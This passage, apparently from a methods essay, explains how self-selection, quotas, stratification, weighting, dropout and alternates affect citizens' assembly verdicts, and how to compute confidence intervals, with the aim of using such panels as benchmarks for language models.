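An algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues published in 2020 aims to give everyone in the population, rather than every volunteer, the same chance of a seat. If one person is four times as likely as another to join the pool, the lottery should be a quarter as likely to pick that person from it. For a volunteer *i* with a probability *q*ᵢ of joining when invited, the chance of being drawn from the pool is:

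*k* × (1/*q*ᵢ) / (sum of 1/*q* over everyone in the pool)

where *k* is the number of seats.

In the city, 320 of 5,000 invited graduates joined the pool, so *q* is 6.4% and 1/*q* is 15.6. For non-graduates, *q* is 1.6% and 1/*q* is 62.5. The sum over the pool is 320 × 15.6 + 80 × 62.5, or about 10,000. A graduate's chance in the lottery is 50 × 15.6/10,000 = 7.8% and a non-graduate's is 31.3%, the same as with the quotas. An invited person's overall chance of reaching the panel is 6.4% × 7.8% = 0.5% for graduates and 1.6% × 31.3% = 0.5% for non-graduates. With a single characteristic, the method adds nothing to a quota. With several, it also protects people with combinations of characteristics, such as young people without a degree in rural areas, whom separate quotas for age, education and region can miss.

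No one can observe *q*. Organisers have data on the people who joined, but they usually know little about those who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compare the pool with a survey of the general population. If a group makes up 10% of the survey but only 5% of the pool, its members must be less likely to join than average. To combine characteristics, the researchers assume that each one may independently give a person a reason to refuse, so the probability of joining is a baseline multiplied by one factor for each characteristic.

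The researchers tested this method on Climate Assembly UK, a 110-seat national citizens' assembly held in 2020. The Sortition Foundation wrote to 30,000 households, reaching an estimated 60,000 people, and 1,715 joined the pool. The researchers compared the pool with 1,915 people from the 2016 European Social Survey. The estimated baseline chance of joining was 8.8%, and the least likely member of the pool had an estimated 0.78% chance. Education had the strongest effect, followed by age. Urban, male and non-white people were also more likely to join.

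Their main theorem guarantees that everyone's chance of reaching the panel comes close to the ideal, which is the number of seats divided by the population, provided that organisers send enough letters. Whether they send enough depends on how many volunteers there would be per seat if everyone were as reluctant as the most reluctant people. For Climate Assembly UK, that ratio is 60,000 × 0.0078/110, or about 4.25. The theorem also limits how far each group's number of seats can vary, but at 4.25 the limits are very loose, and a group entitled to 55 seats could get anything from 22 to 88. In practice, the algorithm never left a group more than five seats from its proportional share.

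Flanigan and colleagues then simulated the whole process with an artificial population of 60 million. Under their algorithm, everyone's chance was close to the ideal. The older program gave some people less than half the ideal chance and others 1.3 times the ideal.

The simulation can't show whether the method removes self-selection in practice, because it treated the estimated joining probabilities as the true ones. The method assumes that two people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to join. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not capture people's decisions accurately, but they doubt that this would systematically bias the results against particular groups. Their view may be reasonable for demographic groups, but it is much less reassuring for groups of people who share an opinion, because an opinion on the topic can be a reason to volunteer.

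### What quotas leave in place

Suppose that 60% of the city's graduates and 40% of its non-graduates support the traffic charge, so overall support is 50%. Supporters are keener to take part than opponents with the same education, so support among the volunteers is higher, at 70% for graduates and 50% for non-graduates. All these figures are invented.

| | Share who are graduates | Support |
|---|---|---|
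| Population | 50% | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50% |
| Pool | 80% | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% |
| Panel with quotas, on average | 50% | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60% |

Support in the pool is 16 points higher than in the city. Education quotas remove the 6 points that come from having too many graduates. The other 10 remain because supporters are over-represented among both graduates and non-graduates. The panel matches the city exactly on education but is still a misleading standard for judging a language model.

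The 2020 algorithm does no better here. It assigns every graduate a 6.4% chance of joining, but the true figures are 7.5% for graduates who support the charge (224 of 3,000) and 4.8% for those who oppose it (96 of 2,000). A graduate's chance of getting from the mailing list to the panel is therefore 0.58% for supporters and 0.38% for opponents, while the algorithm would report 0.5% for both.

Quotas can make an estimate worse. Suppose instead that volunteers are less favourable than other people of the same education, with 55% support among graduates and 30% among non-graduates. Support in the pool is then 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50%, which is exactly right because the excess of graduates cancels out the volunteers' lower support. Quotas correct only the excess of graduates, so support in the panel falls to 42.5%. There is no reason to expect errors to cancel like this, so quotas are still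 the sensible choice when graduates are over-represented. But a good demographic match is not in itself evidence that the verdict is closer to the truth.

Adding quotas helps only if the new characteristics are related to both volunteering and opinion. Members of the Austrian assemblies had an unusually strong belief in their control over their own lives, and extra quotas for occupation or household size might not have removed that difference.

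### When stratification narrows sampling error

Stratification divides a population into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of people from each. Apart from its effect on bias, it can reduce sampling error, since chance can no longer give the panel too many people from one group. It helps more when the strata differ more in opinion.

Suppose for now that everyone accepts the invitation, and that two strata of equal size have 80% and 20% support, so overall support is 50%. In a simple random sample of 50, the variance of the share is 0.5 × 0.5/50. In a stratified sample with 25 people from each stratum, only variation within strata remains, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50, which is 0.64 times as large. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the interval shrinks by a fifth, from ±13.9 points to ±11.1. The stratified panel of 50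 is as precise as a simple random sample of 78.

If support is 55% in one stratum and 45% in the other, the variance ratio is 0.2475/0.25 = 0.99, and the interval barely narrows, from ±13.9 to ±13.8 points. With support at 60% among the city's graduates and 40% among non-graduates, the ratio is 0.96, which improves precision about as much as adding two seats.

Most organisers can't know in advance which groups will differ after deliberation, so they may stratify by the wrong characteristic. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, proved that this can increase the variance by a factor of at most (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k*), where *n* is the size of the population and *k* the number of seats. For the 99-member Irish assembly that recommended legalising abortion, that factor is about 1.00003. The proof requires each stratum to be large enough for at least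 one seat, and it requires a particular way of rounding when a stratum is entitled to a fractional number of seats, such as 2.4.

They then measured the benefits with two rounds of a large American survey, treating the 1,714 respondents from 2014 and the 1,956 from 2016 as populations and drawing panels of 50. When a computer picked the strata by running through demographic characteristics in random order, the typical gain was equivalent to adding about one seat to a simple random sample. On average, a stratified panel of 50 was as good as a simple random sample of 51.5 in 2014 and 54 in 2016, although a few unusually large gains raised the 2016 average. One of the researchers also designed strata by hand, after seeing some of the respondents' political attitudes but not the ones used for the test. For several of the test attitudes, his strata produced a gain of more than four seats.

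The strata helped most on a question about whether government should reduce income inequality, where they would have cut the variance by 14.9% without rounding. That makes a panel of 50 about as precise as an unstratified panel of 58 or 59. The reduction was 3.7% for a question about spending on parks, which divides demographic groups much less. Tailoring the strata to a known topic did not reliably help. When the researcher redesigned them for one specific question in each year, he gained about one seat on help with medical costs and lost slightly on taxes.

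Spada and Peixoto are much more critical of stratification. They imagine organisers who want to cover every combination of age, income, education, region and gender, with two groups for gender and five for each of the others. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so the panel needs at least 1,250 members to include one person of each kind. If one of the five-group characteristics has a minority of 10%, the number rises to 2,500. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) similarly points out that the number of quotas grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, and that a panel can't satisfy them all.

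Spada and Peixoto conclude that stratification can prevent extreme results, such as a panel of only men, but can't justify a small sample. Benadè and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since even their best strata leave a panel of 50 with a margin of error of nearly 13 points. However, reducing sampling error doesn't require a member from every combination of traits. Fifty strata that group similar people are enough to reduce it somewhat, and the theorem shows that stratifying can barely increase it. Spada and Peixoto also see no clear benefit for representativeness in strictly enforcing two or three quotas and treating the rest loosely. That seems too pessimistic when the pool is skewed, since a quota on education alone removed 6 of the city's 16 points of bias.

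More seriously for real panels, the theorem assumes that everyone selected takes part, and Benadè and colleagues list refusals as an open problem. When people can refuse, stratification makes panel results vary less around the average opinion of volunteers with the right demographic mix. In the city, the panels would cluster a little more tightly around 60%, while the true figure is 50%.

### Weighting after the event

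Deliberative polls record each participant's answers separately, so analysts can correct an imbalance afterwards by counting some people more than others. The simplest method, post-stratification, gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

A deliberative poll of 200 people from the city's pool, without quotas, might have had 160 graduates and 40 non-graduates. Each graduate's weight would be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each non-graduate's would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 112 of the graduates and 20 of the non-graduates supported the charge, unweighted support would be 132/200 = 66%. Weighted support would be (112 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5)/200 = 60%, the same figure that quotas gave.

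Weights can become large. At the 2023 Meta forum, Brazilians with no more than primary schooling counted on average as 2.75 people each, because they made up 22% of the population but only 8% of the sample. Such large weights widen the confidence interval.

With many characteristics, most combinations have one participant or none, and analysts can't weight up an empty group. They often use calibration instead, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each characteristic separately. Like separate quotas for age and education, this doesn't control the proportion of young graduates.

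Inverse-probability weighting weights each person by the inverse of their chance of ending up in the sample, so someone with a chance of 1 in 100 stands for 100 people. That chance has to cover the whole process, including both joining the pool and being drawn in the lottery. In the city's quota panel, a graduate had a 7.8% chance in the lottery and a non-graduate 31.3%, so weights based on the lottery alone would be 12.8 and 3.2. Applying them would undo the quotas and bring support back to 66%, the figure for the pool. When the lottery chance is multiplied by the chance of joining, both groups have a probability of 0.5% and equal weights. An analyst who has an organiser's exact leximin probabilities therefore still needs the chance of joining, which can only be estimated from the recorded characteristics.

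Like quotas, both kinds of weights can't correct a bias that exists within every group. Flanigan and colleagues describe their lottery as a way of reweighting the pool. If supporters are over-represented among both graduates and non-graduates, giving either group more seats or larger weights can't bring in the missing opponents. Spada and Peixoto make the same point about willingness to volunteer, which no national statistics record.

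One advantage of quotas over weights is that they take effect before the discussion starts. In the poll with 160 graduates, a table of eight would have had six or seven graduates on average, and the other one or two people would have heard mostly graduates' arguments. As Benadè and colleagues note, organisers might defend weighting the final votes, but they can't weight a member's influence on the debate. Weighted answers from such a poll show what these non-graduates concluded in a mostly graduate group, and they might have concluded something else in a balanced one.

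Weighting is also politically awkward for citizens' assemblies. Spada and Peixoto point out that each member's vote counts equally, and that giving some votes more weight would require a different idea of legitimate decision-making. Some Brazilian cities gave extra weight to the preferences of excluded groups when citizens decided on parts of the budget, but they are phasing this out. A researcher who only wants an estimate doesn't face this problem and can weight the ballots if the organisers release them with the members' characteristics. The result is the researcher's estimate and may differ from the assembly's decision.

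### Quotas on prior attitudes

If supporters are more likely to volunteer, organisers can ask volunteers their opinion and set a quota for it. The city would give 25 seats to supporters of the charge and 25 to opponents, so the panel's initial support would be 50%. This addresses the difference that education quotas missed. It also reduces sampling error if initial views predict final ones. For example, if 80% of initial supporters and 20% of initial opponents favour the charge at the end, the interval shrinks by a fifth, as calculated above.

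Climate Assembly UK shows how difficult this can be. The organisers recorded how concerned each volunteer was about climate change, as well as demographic details. People who were "not at all concerned" should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats, but Flanigan and colleagues found only four of them among the 1,715 volunteers. If the 6.5 seats reflect their true share of the population, about 3,500 of the 60,000 people reached were unconcerned, and roughly one in 900 of them volunteered, compared with about one in 35 overall.

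The panel therefore could not be proportional, even with all four unconcerned volunteers on it. Flanigan and colleagues left climate concern out of their main analysis for this reason, and they say the organisers should have invited many more people. If people had volunteered at the same rate, the organisers would have had to reach nearly 100,000 to expect six or seven unconcerned volunteers. Weighting could correct the four members' share, but each would then count as 1.6 people. If one of them changed their mind, the result would move by 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for most other members.

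It's also doubtful that those four represent the rest. Most people who don't care about climate change don't want to spend weekends discussing it, so the few who do are probably unusual in some other way. Sending more letters would bring in more people like them.

The quota also needs a reliable figure for the population. The census provides one for age but not for opinions, so organisers rely on a survey, and any error in the survey carries over into the panel. Volunteers can also misstate their opinions to improve their chances of selection, which is harder to detect than a false age. Spada and Peixoto add that someone has to decide which attitudes to set quotas for. An assembly on climate policy could have quotas for concern about the climate, party preference or trust in government, and each choice could lead to a different panel.

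A panel that matches the public perfectly on initial opinion can still reach a different final opinion. Suppose that after deliberation 80% of all the city's supporters would still favour the charge, and so would 30% of its opponents. The public's considered support would be 55%. If the supporters who volunteer are more committed and 90% of them still favour the charge, a panel of 25 supporters and 25 opponents will end at 60% on average. This error would not show up in the questionnaire before the event, because the quota had already fixed support there at 50%.

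## Who drops out and who takes part in discussion

A panel that meets every quota when it is drawn may no longer meet them when the first session begins, often months later, because some members withdraw or don't turn up. Others leave partway through. The final vote or questionnaire counts only the members who stay to the end, so the verdict can differ from what the whole panel would have concluded.

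### Who leaves

Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compared dropout across 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada, in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Dropout rates were substantially higher among young people, racial minorities, indigenous people, and people with the least education or without stable housing. The pattern was largely the same in both countries, although different organisations ran the assemblies. Assos and colleagues think the causes are mostly practical. Anyone can fall ill or lose childcare at the last minute, but people with less money find it harder to come anyway. People with little education are also less likely to volunteer in the first place.

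The comparison takes one characteristic at a time, so it can't separate the effects of related ones. For example, it can't show whether age or housing matters more, because young people are more likely to rent. Dropout rates also depend on when the counting starts. In two of the American assemblies, a fairly large number of people declined or did not reply when told they had been selected. Assos and colleagues left these people out of the data they used to estimate dropout, because problems with recruitment may have been to blame.

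Turnover can be very high when a mini-public lasts more than a year. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 seats for ordinary citizens. According to the Assembly's *Selection of members*, the organisers replaced 53 people, 20 of whom had agreed to take part but never came to a meeting. A spokeswoman quoted in The Irish Times' *Who exactly are the citizens in the Citizens' Assembly?* said that most of those who withdrew had personal reasons, such as illness, a sick relative or a change of job. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *shortcut 2*, a briefing from a German foundation, attributes the turnover mainly to the lack of payment for 20 days of meetings. The two explanations are compatible, since someone with a new job may be less willing to give up weekends without pay.

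None of this shows that the people who left held different opinions from those who finished. The best evidence on that question comes from a 2012 experiment in Finland in which people discussed immigration. Karjalainen and Rapeli (2015), in *Who will not deliberate?*, followed recruitment from 12,000 people to the 207 who took part. Age and life situation were the main predictors of who was lost during recruitment, but a negative opinion of immigration and a reluctance to face conflicting opinions were also important.

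Karjalainen and Rapeli use "attrition" for losses at several stages of recruitment, so their result combines self-selection with dropout after selection. It still gives a reason to expect that dropout on divisive topics will be related to people's opinions. For example, someone who dislikes hearing opposing views may accept an invitation and then withdraw when the briefing material arrives.

### How far dropout shifts a verdict

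The effect of dropout on a verdict depends on two numbers. One is the share of the panel that drops out, *d*. The other is the gap between the completers' average answer and the one that the leavers would have given if they had stayed to the end. The full panel's average combines the two groups:

full panel = (1 − *d*) × completers + *d* × leavers

Subtracting this from the completers' average gives the error:

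completers − full panel = *d* × (completers − leavers)

If 15% of members drop out, and support is 60% among those who finish but would have been 40% among those who left, the full panel would have ended at 57%. The result from those who finished is therefore 3 points too high (0.15 × 20).

The same formula applies to people who decline the invitation, with *d* as the share who decline. At an acceptance rate of 3%, a 20-point gap between those who accept and those who decline would shift the result by 0.97 × 20 = 19.4 points. Dropout is usually a smaller problem than self-selection because fewer people drop out than decline.

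Large differences in dropout between demographic groups may barely change a panel's verdict. Suppose a panel of 100 has 30 young members, 70% of whom support a proposal, and 70 older members, 50% of whom do. Support in the full panel is 56%. If nine young and seven older members leave, the dropout rates are 30% and 10%. Support still falls only to 55%, as long as those who leave are split the same way as those who stay in their age group.

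Dropout that depends on opinion does more damage. In the same panel, 56 members support the proposal and 44 oppose it. If three supporters and 11 opponents leave, fewer people are missing than before, but support rises to 53 of 86, or 62%. If the departures are spread evenly across age groups, the panel's demographic balance will be nearly perfect. An organiser who checks only the quotas would worry about the first panel and approve the second. (All these figures are invented.)

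### Dropout that looks like a change of mind

A deliberative poll starts with 200 members, 100 of whom favour a proposal. Forty members leave before the end, including only ten supporters. Nobody changes their mind, but 90 of the remaining 160 members are supporters, so support is now 56.25%. An organiser who compares this with the initial 50% will report a rise of more than six percentage points.

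Dropout can also hide a real change. If 30 of the 40 leavers had been in favour, the 160 who stayed would have included 70 supporters at the start. If ten opponents then changed their minds, support would end at 80 of 160, or 50%, the same share as in the full panel at the start.

Before-and-after figures must therefore use the same people. In the first example, support among the 160 people who finished was 56.25% both times, so the calculated change is correctly zero. The rule applies to each question separately, because someone may answer a question in the first round and leave it blank in the second. The rule is especially important when a language model is judged against opinion change. If the benchmark included the false six-point rise, a chatbot that did not change people's opinions would seem to have missed an effect of deliberation.

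Comparing the same people before and after removes the false change, but the result describes only the completers. If 90% of the completers who started in favour are still in favour at the end, and 30% of those who started against have switched to being in favour, there are 81 + 21 = 102 supporters out of 160, or 63.75%, a rise of 7.5 points.

If the leavers had stayed and reacted like completers with the same initial opinion, nine of the ten supporters and nine of the 30 opponents would have been in favour at the end. Support in the full panel would then have risen by 10 points, from 50% to 60% (120 of 200). This is a larger rise than among the completers, because a larger share of the full panel began as opponents and could be persuaded. Comparing the full panel's initial 50% with the completers' final 63.75% would have given a rise of 13.75 points.

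This adjustment makes good use of the first questionnaire, which the people who dropped out had also answered. But it assumes that they would have changed their minds as much as people with similar answers who stayed, and the Finnish results make that doubtful. Opponents who leave because they don't want to hear the other side would probably have been harder to persuade than opponents who stayed.

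### How much the missing answers could matter

An analyst can calculate worst-case bounds without assuming anything about the leavers, as for people who decline an invitation. Suppose a panel starts with 150 members, 135 complete it, and 81 of those agree with a proposal. Support among completers is 60%. If all 15 leavers would have disagreed, the full panel's support is 81/150 = 54%. If all 15 would have agreed, it is 96/150 = 64%. The full panel's support must therefore lie between 54% and 64%.

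The range is only as wide as the dropout share, here 10 points, compared with 97 points when 97% of the people invited decline. It is therefore often narrow enough to settle whether the full panel would have had a majority:

| Dropout share | Width of the range | Support among completers that guarantees a majority of the full panel |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | more than 52.6% |
| 10% | 10 points | more than 55.6% |
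| 20% | 20 points | more than 62.5% |
| 30% | 30 points | more than 71.4% |

The hypothetical city's assembly on a traffic charge fails this test. It began with 50 members, and 25 of the 44 who finished voted for the charge. If all 50 had voted, support could have been anywhere from 50% to 62%, so the six who left could have turned a clear majority into a tie.

The Irish Times reported that four members had left the Irish assembly while it was considering the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion, and that the organisers had not yet replaced them. Those four alone could have changed the support for any option by at most about four percentage points. This estimate covers only the original members' missing answers and does not account for how much a different panel's conclusion might have differed.

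### Choosing spare members

Many organisers select alternates, spare members who can fill empty seats. They have to choose these alternates before they know who will leave, because many dropouts happen on or just before the first day, when it is too late to recruit anyone. Assos and colleagues describe two common approaches. Some organisers draw a complete second panel with the same quotas and pay its members to attend the first day. Others start with a larger panel that includes extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts.

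If organisers choose alternates as a smaller copy of the panel, they may lack replacements for the members most likely to drop out. Suppose a panel of 40 must have two indigenous members, and the organisers choose ten alternates. Scaling down the quota gives half a person, so the alternates may include one indigenous person or none. But indigenous members dropped out at an above-average rate in the 25 assemblies.

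Choosing a substitute for each departing member separately can also leave quotas unmet. Suppose a young graduate and an older non-graduate leave, and only young non-graduates and older graduates are available to replace them. One of each would restore both the age and education quotas. Two young non-graduates would seem just as suitable if each were judged separately, but together they would leave the panel one older person and one graduate short.

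Assos and colleagues developed a method that deals with both problems. It works as follows:

1. Organisers use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. The model has the same form as the one that Flanigan and colleagues used for the chance of joining a pool.
2. A computer simulates the dropouts by tossing a weighted coin for every member. It repeats this 300 times, because even a panel of 40 has more than a trillion possible combinations of leavers.
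3. For any possible set of alternates, the program finds the best replacements in each simulation and measures how far the repaired panel still is from its quotas.
4. It selects the set with the smallest average distance. Once the real dropouts are known, the organisers fill the seats with whichever alternates best restore the quotas.

The program measures a panel's distance from its quotas by dividing each group's shortfall or excess by that group's upper quota and adding up the results. If a panel needs between 19 and 21 women and has only 17, this contributes 2/21, or about 0.1. Assos and colleagues also tried a stricter measure that records only whether the panel meets every quota, but it can fail badly when the estimated dropout rates are slightly wrong. If one group never drops out and another occasionally does, but the estimates swap them, the program may choose all the alternates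 from the group that never drops out. With the first measure, the damage from such errors grows only in proportion to their size.

In simulations based on the three American assemblies, the method needed only one alternate for every two panel members to restore the quotas as well as organisers could have by waiting to see who left and then choosing replacements from the whole pool. But these simulations treated the estimated dropout rates as correct.

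The results were less clear when the researchers estimated dropout rates for each assembly from the other two and compared the methods using the members who had actually left. In one assembly, the method seemed to do best. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better, though one of these assemblies had only a single dropout. Most of the 25 assemblies had recorded characteristics too differently to be used for the estimates. The data also lacked some facts that organisers consider important, such as how far members live from the venue. The current evidence therefore supports choosing good combinations of alternates more strongly than it supports predicting who will leave.

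### Preparing for dropouts that happen together

Assos and colleagues assume that each member's decision to leave is independent of everyone else's, since members usually don't know one another beforehand. But strangers can have the same reason to stay away. If each member of a panel of 50 has an independent 10% chance of missing the first day, about five people will be missing on average, and more than ten only about once in 100 times. If 20 of them instead miss the day only when their shared railway line is closed, and it has a 10% chance of being closed, each person's chance of absence is unchanged, but at least 20 members will be missing one time in ten.

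Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, designed a lottery to select a panel that should still be about the right size and close to its quotas after dropouts, so organisers don't need separate alternates. Organisers start with an estimate of each volunteer's chance of dropping out and decide how far off these estimates might be, for example by up to 15 percentage points. They can also limit how high or low anyone's chance of selection may be.

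One part of the program then assigns each volunteer a chance of selection. Another part looks for the pattern of dropouts that would damage the panel most. The pattern must stay within the margin of error and leave the expected number of dropouts in the pool unchanged, but people may drop out together in any combination. The first part adjusts the selection chances in response, and the process repeats, 1,000 times in the experiments. The chances averaged over all rounds give close to the best possible protection against the worst case. A final lottery uses these averages to select the panel.

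The researchers tried this on data from six Australian assemblies and compared it with a version of Assos and colleagues' method that selects a whole panel. They tested each method against errors of up to 15 points in the direction that would hurt it most. The table gives the expected number of members after dropout:

| Assembly | Intended size | Gambhir and colleagues | Assos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
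| 1 | 51 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 2 | 52 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 41 | 40.5 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 47 | 49.9 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 49 | 62.8 | 67.8 |

Gambhir and colleagues conclude that their design does far better on panel size. It came closer to the target size in all but the first of the six assemblies, though in the sixth the panel was still nearly 14 people too large. The program treats panel size as another quota, so it sometimes accepts a panel of the wrong size to come closer to the other quotas.

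The experiments did not test correlated dropout. Finding the worst joint pattern was too slow, so the researchers searched only for the worst individual dropout rates and simulated independent departures. The protection against people leaving together rests on a mathematical proof, which applies fully only before the final lottery. In the experiments, that lottery often moved the panel further from its quotas. The researchers also found that overestimating the error in the dropout rates generally did more harm than underestimating it.

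Limits on selection chances help anyone who wants to estimate public opinion, because inverse-probability weights can't make up for people who had no chance of selection. In all six assemblies, the older method gave some volunteers no chance of a seat and guaranteed seats to others.

### What replacements cannot restore

Both methods are designed to protect a panel's size and quotas, but they use no information about what the leavers would have concluded. In the earlier example with 15% dropout, support was 60% among the completers and would have been 40% among the leavers, so the full panel would have reached 57%. If the organisers replace every leaver with someone of the same age, sex and education, the replacements may well think like the completers, because they too were willing to come and stay. Support would then remain at 60%, three points too high.

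Replacing members who drop out also makes missing answers harder to see. If a panel has 150 seats and 150 votes but 15 of the voters are replacements, it appears complete, although the answers of 15 original members are missing. To calculate the worst cases, an analyst needs to know how many of the voters were original members and how they voted, so organisers should publish separate figures for the original members and for those who joined later.

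Ireland followed the usual practice. According to Participedia, an online database of participation projects, its Citizens' Assembly replaced each member who left with someone who met the same demographic criteria. But late recruitment can introduce new errors. After the January 2018 meeting, the chair learned that seven new members, who had already attended and voted, had not been recruited by the agreed method. The Citizens' Assembly (2018) excluded them from then on, and after one more withdrawal it listed 91 members for its final meeting.

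Alternates work best when they replace people who fail to appear at the start, because they can then attend every session. Someone who joins later has missed part of the evidence and discussion. The Irish assembly covered five separate topics, so a newcomer could still hear the whole case on the next one, which isn't possible when an assembly spends all its weekends on a single question.

### Missed sessions and skipped questions

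A member can stay on the panel until the final vote and still miss much of the programme. Suppose that 20 of the 100 members who stay to the end miss the session on what a proposal would cost, and that attending it would have lowered support among them by 15 points. The panel's support is then 0.20 × 15 = 3 points higher than it would have been with full attendance. The verdict is still a correct count of the members' views, but it is a less accurate estimate of what the public would think after the whole programme.

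Missing a session may have no effect on a person's answer, perhaps because the session dealt with another topic. This is hard to tell afterwards, because comparing people who attended with people who didn't is unreliable. Those who skip a session on costs, for example, may have cared less about costs to begin with. Attendance records at least show which verdicts could have been affected.

Skipped questions are another form of missing data, and the range of possible results is calculated in the same way. If 80 of 100 completers answer a question and 48 of them agree, the reported figure is 60%, but support among all 100 could be from 48% to 68%. A panel with very little dropout may therefore still give an uncertain verdict on its most technical question if many members skip it.

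A blank response, however, can come from someone who thought about the question and remains undecided, or from someone who ran out of time or did not understand it. The undecided person has reached a conclusion, unlike the other, and it would be wrong to count them as a hidden supporter or opponent. A "don't know" option and clear wording help to separate the two cases. *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens' Convention*, about a French mini-public on the end of life, recommends that future conventions word their votes more clearly and take more time over them.

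The outcome also depends on the voting rule. In the example, 48 votes are a majority of those cast but not of the 100 members, so two assemblies with identical ballots but different voting rules could report opposite decisions. A researcher comparing a model with a panel needs the numbers of votes for, against and blank as well as the official outcome.

### Unequal speaking time

In small-group discussions, some people usually talk much more than others. The European Citizens' Panels of 2021 and 2022 had 800 randomly selected participants from across the European Union, divided into four panels of 200. Observers and participants reported that women, young people and people with less education tended to speak less in the small groups. Marlène Gerber had made similar observations at Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll with participants from several European countries. The evidence from the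 citizens' panels comes from observation and interviews and doesn't include timed speaking shares.

Some quiet participants said they did not feel entitled to speak, and others felt they knew too little. They had not chosen their topics, which included the rule of law and the economy, and many found the briefing document hard to read. Women and young people spoke more as the sessions went on, which may mean that facilitation helped. But one young woman said that when her facilitator asked her to contribute, she panicked and did not say what she wanted to. Equal speaking time is therefore not enough, because someone can use their full share without expressing their real opinion.

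Online panels should make participation easier to measure. *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, by Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone, uses data on speaking, interrupting and voting from the 2023 Meta forum on chatbots to examine whether people who joined in later waves of recruitment took part differently from those who joined early. If reluctant people eventually join but then hardly speak, extra invitations to raise acceptance rates will improve the panel's composition more than its discussion.

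Unequal speaking time does not necessarily change the verdict. Five Lessons notes that a vote lets members express an opinion without justifying it, so a silent member's vote counts as much as the most talkative member's. If the quiet members listened, made up their own minds and had no new arguments, a more equal discussion would have produced the same result.

When quiet members know something the others don't, their silence can affect everyone's vote, and counting the ballots equally does not correct this. For example, if an assembly is considering a charge on cars and the only night-shift workers at a table say nothing, the others may never learn that there are no buses at night.

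Quiet members may also go along with the others. Suppose 30 people on a panel of 100 rarely speak. Left to their own judgment, 12 of these 30 would support a proposal, as would 40 of the other 70, so support would be 52%. If six of the 18 quiet opponents adopt the view of the more confident speakers, support rises to 58%. A participant in the European panels described a similar effect, saying that people given unfamiliar topics would follow the majority or pick up ideas that were not really their own. A secret ballot protects people from pressure when they vote, but they may already have deferred to others by then.

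The influence of talkative members also depends on the format of the mini-public. In a deliberative poll they can influence the answers to fixed questions, while in an assembly that writes its own recommendations they can also influence the options. If a few people do most of the drafting, a proposal that quieter members would have preferred may never reach the ballot, and members can't tell from the vote that it is missing, even if all votes count equally.

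## How wide the confidence interval on a verdict is

Even if everyone invited accepted and stayed to the end, a panel's verdict would differ from the public's by chance. A confidence interval covers only this chance error, not self-selection bias.

### The interval for a share

If a share *p* of a random panel of *n* members supports a proposal, the usual 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

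The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random panel's share and the population's. About 95% of panels land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The amount on either side of *p* is the margin of error, and it is largest when opinion is evenly split:

| Completers | Margin at 50% support | Smallest majority whose interval excludes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 points | 27 votes (67.5%) |
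| 100 | ±9.8 points | 60 votes (60%) |
| 150 | ±8.0 points | 88 votes (58.7%) |
| 250 | ±6.2 points | 141 votes (56.4%) |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 272 votes (54.4%) |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 531 votes (53.1%) |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. In a panel of 40, a vote of 26 to 14 is compatible with an evenly divided public.

The last column uses a different formula because the usual one is unreliable for small panels whose members nearly all agree. If 38 of 40 members vote yes, the usual interval runs from 88% to 102%. If all 40 vote yes, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though 40 votes can't prove that nobody in the country disagrees. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed share, which makes the error far too small when that share is close to 0 or 100%.

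The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It goes through every possible true share, gives each one its own standard error, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 of their standard errors from the observed result. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 38 votes out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99%, and for a unanimous panel of 40 it runs from 91% to 100%. For 24 votes out of 40 it runs from 45% to 74%, almost the same as the usual interval. Adding two imaginary yes votes and two no votes before using the usual formula gives nearly the same limits as the Wilson interval.

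### Population size and subgroups

The size of the population hardly affects the margin. Strictly, the margin should be multiplied by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the number of people in the population. For a panel of 100 in a town of 20,000, this reduces the margin from 9.80 to 9.78 points. In a country of 60 million, the reduction is too small to notice.

Spada, in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*, says a 5-point margin of error requires a sample of about 370 for a population of 20,000. For 60 million people, the required sample is 384. The same article mentions a sample of more than 16,000 for a population of over a million, but nearly all of the increase from 370 comes from requiring a 1-point margin and 99% confidence rather than from the larger population.

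Results for subgroups are much less certain than the overall verdict, because only the subgroup's members count towards *n*. If a panel of 100 has 12 members under 25 and six of them support a proposal, the Wilson interval for young people runs from 25% to 75%. Comparisons between subgroups are also imprecise. With 50 women and 50 men on the panel, the difference between their levels of support has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, twice that of the overall verdict.

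The margin of error also widens when results from an event that combines several countries are broken down by country. The 1,545 participants in the 2023 Meta forum on chatbots would have a margin of 2.5 points if they were one random sample from one population. The 393 Americans have a margin of 4.9 points, and a tenth of those Americans would have a margin of nearly 16 points.

### The interval for an average change

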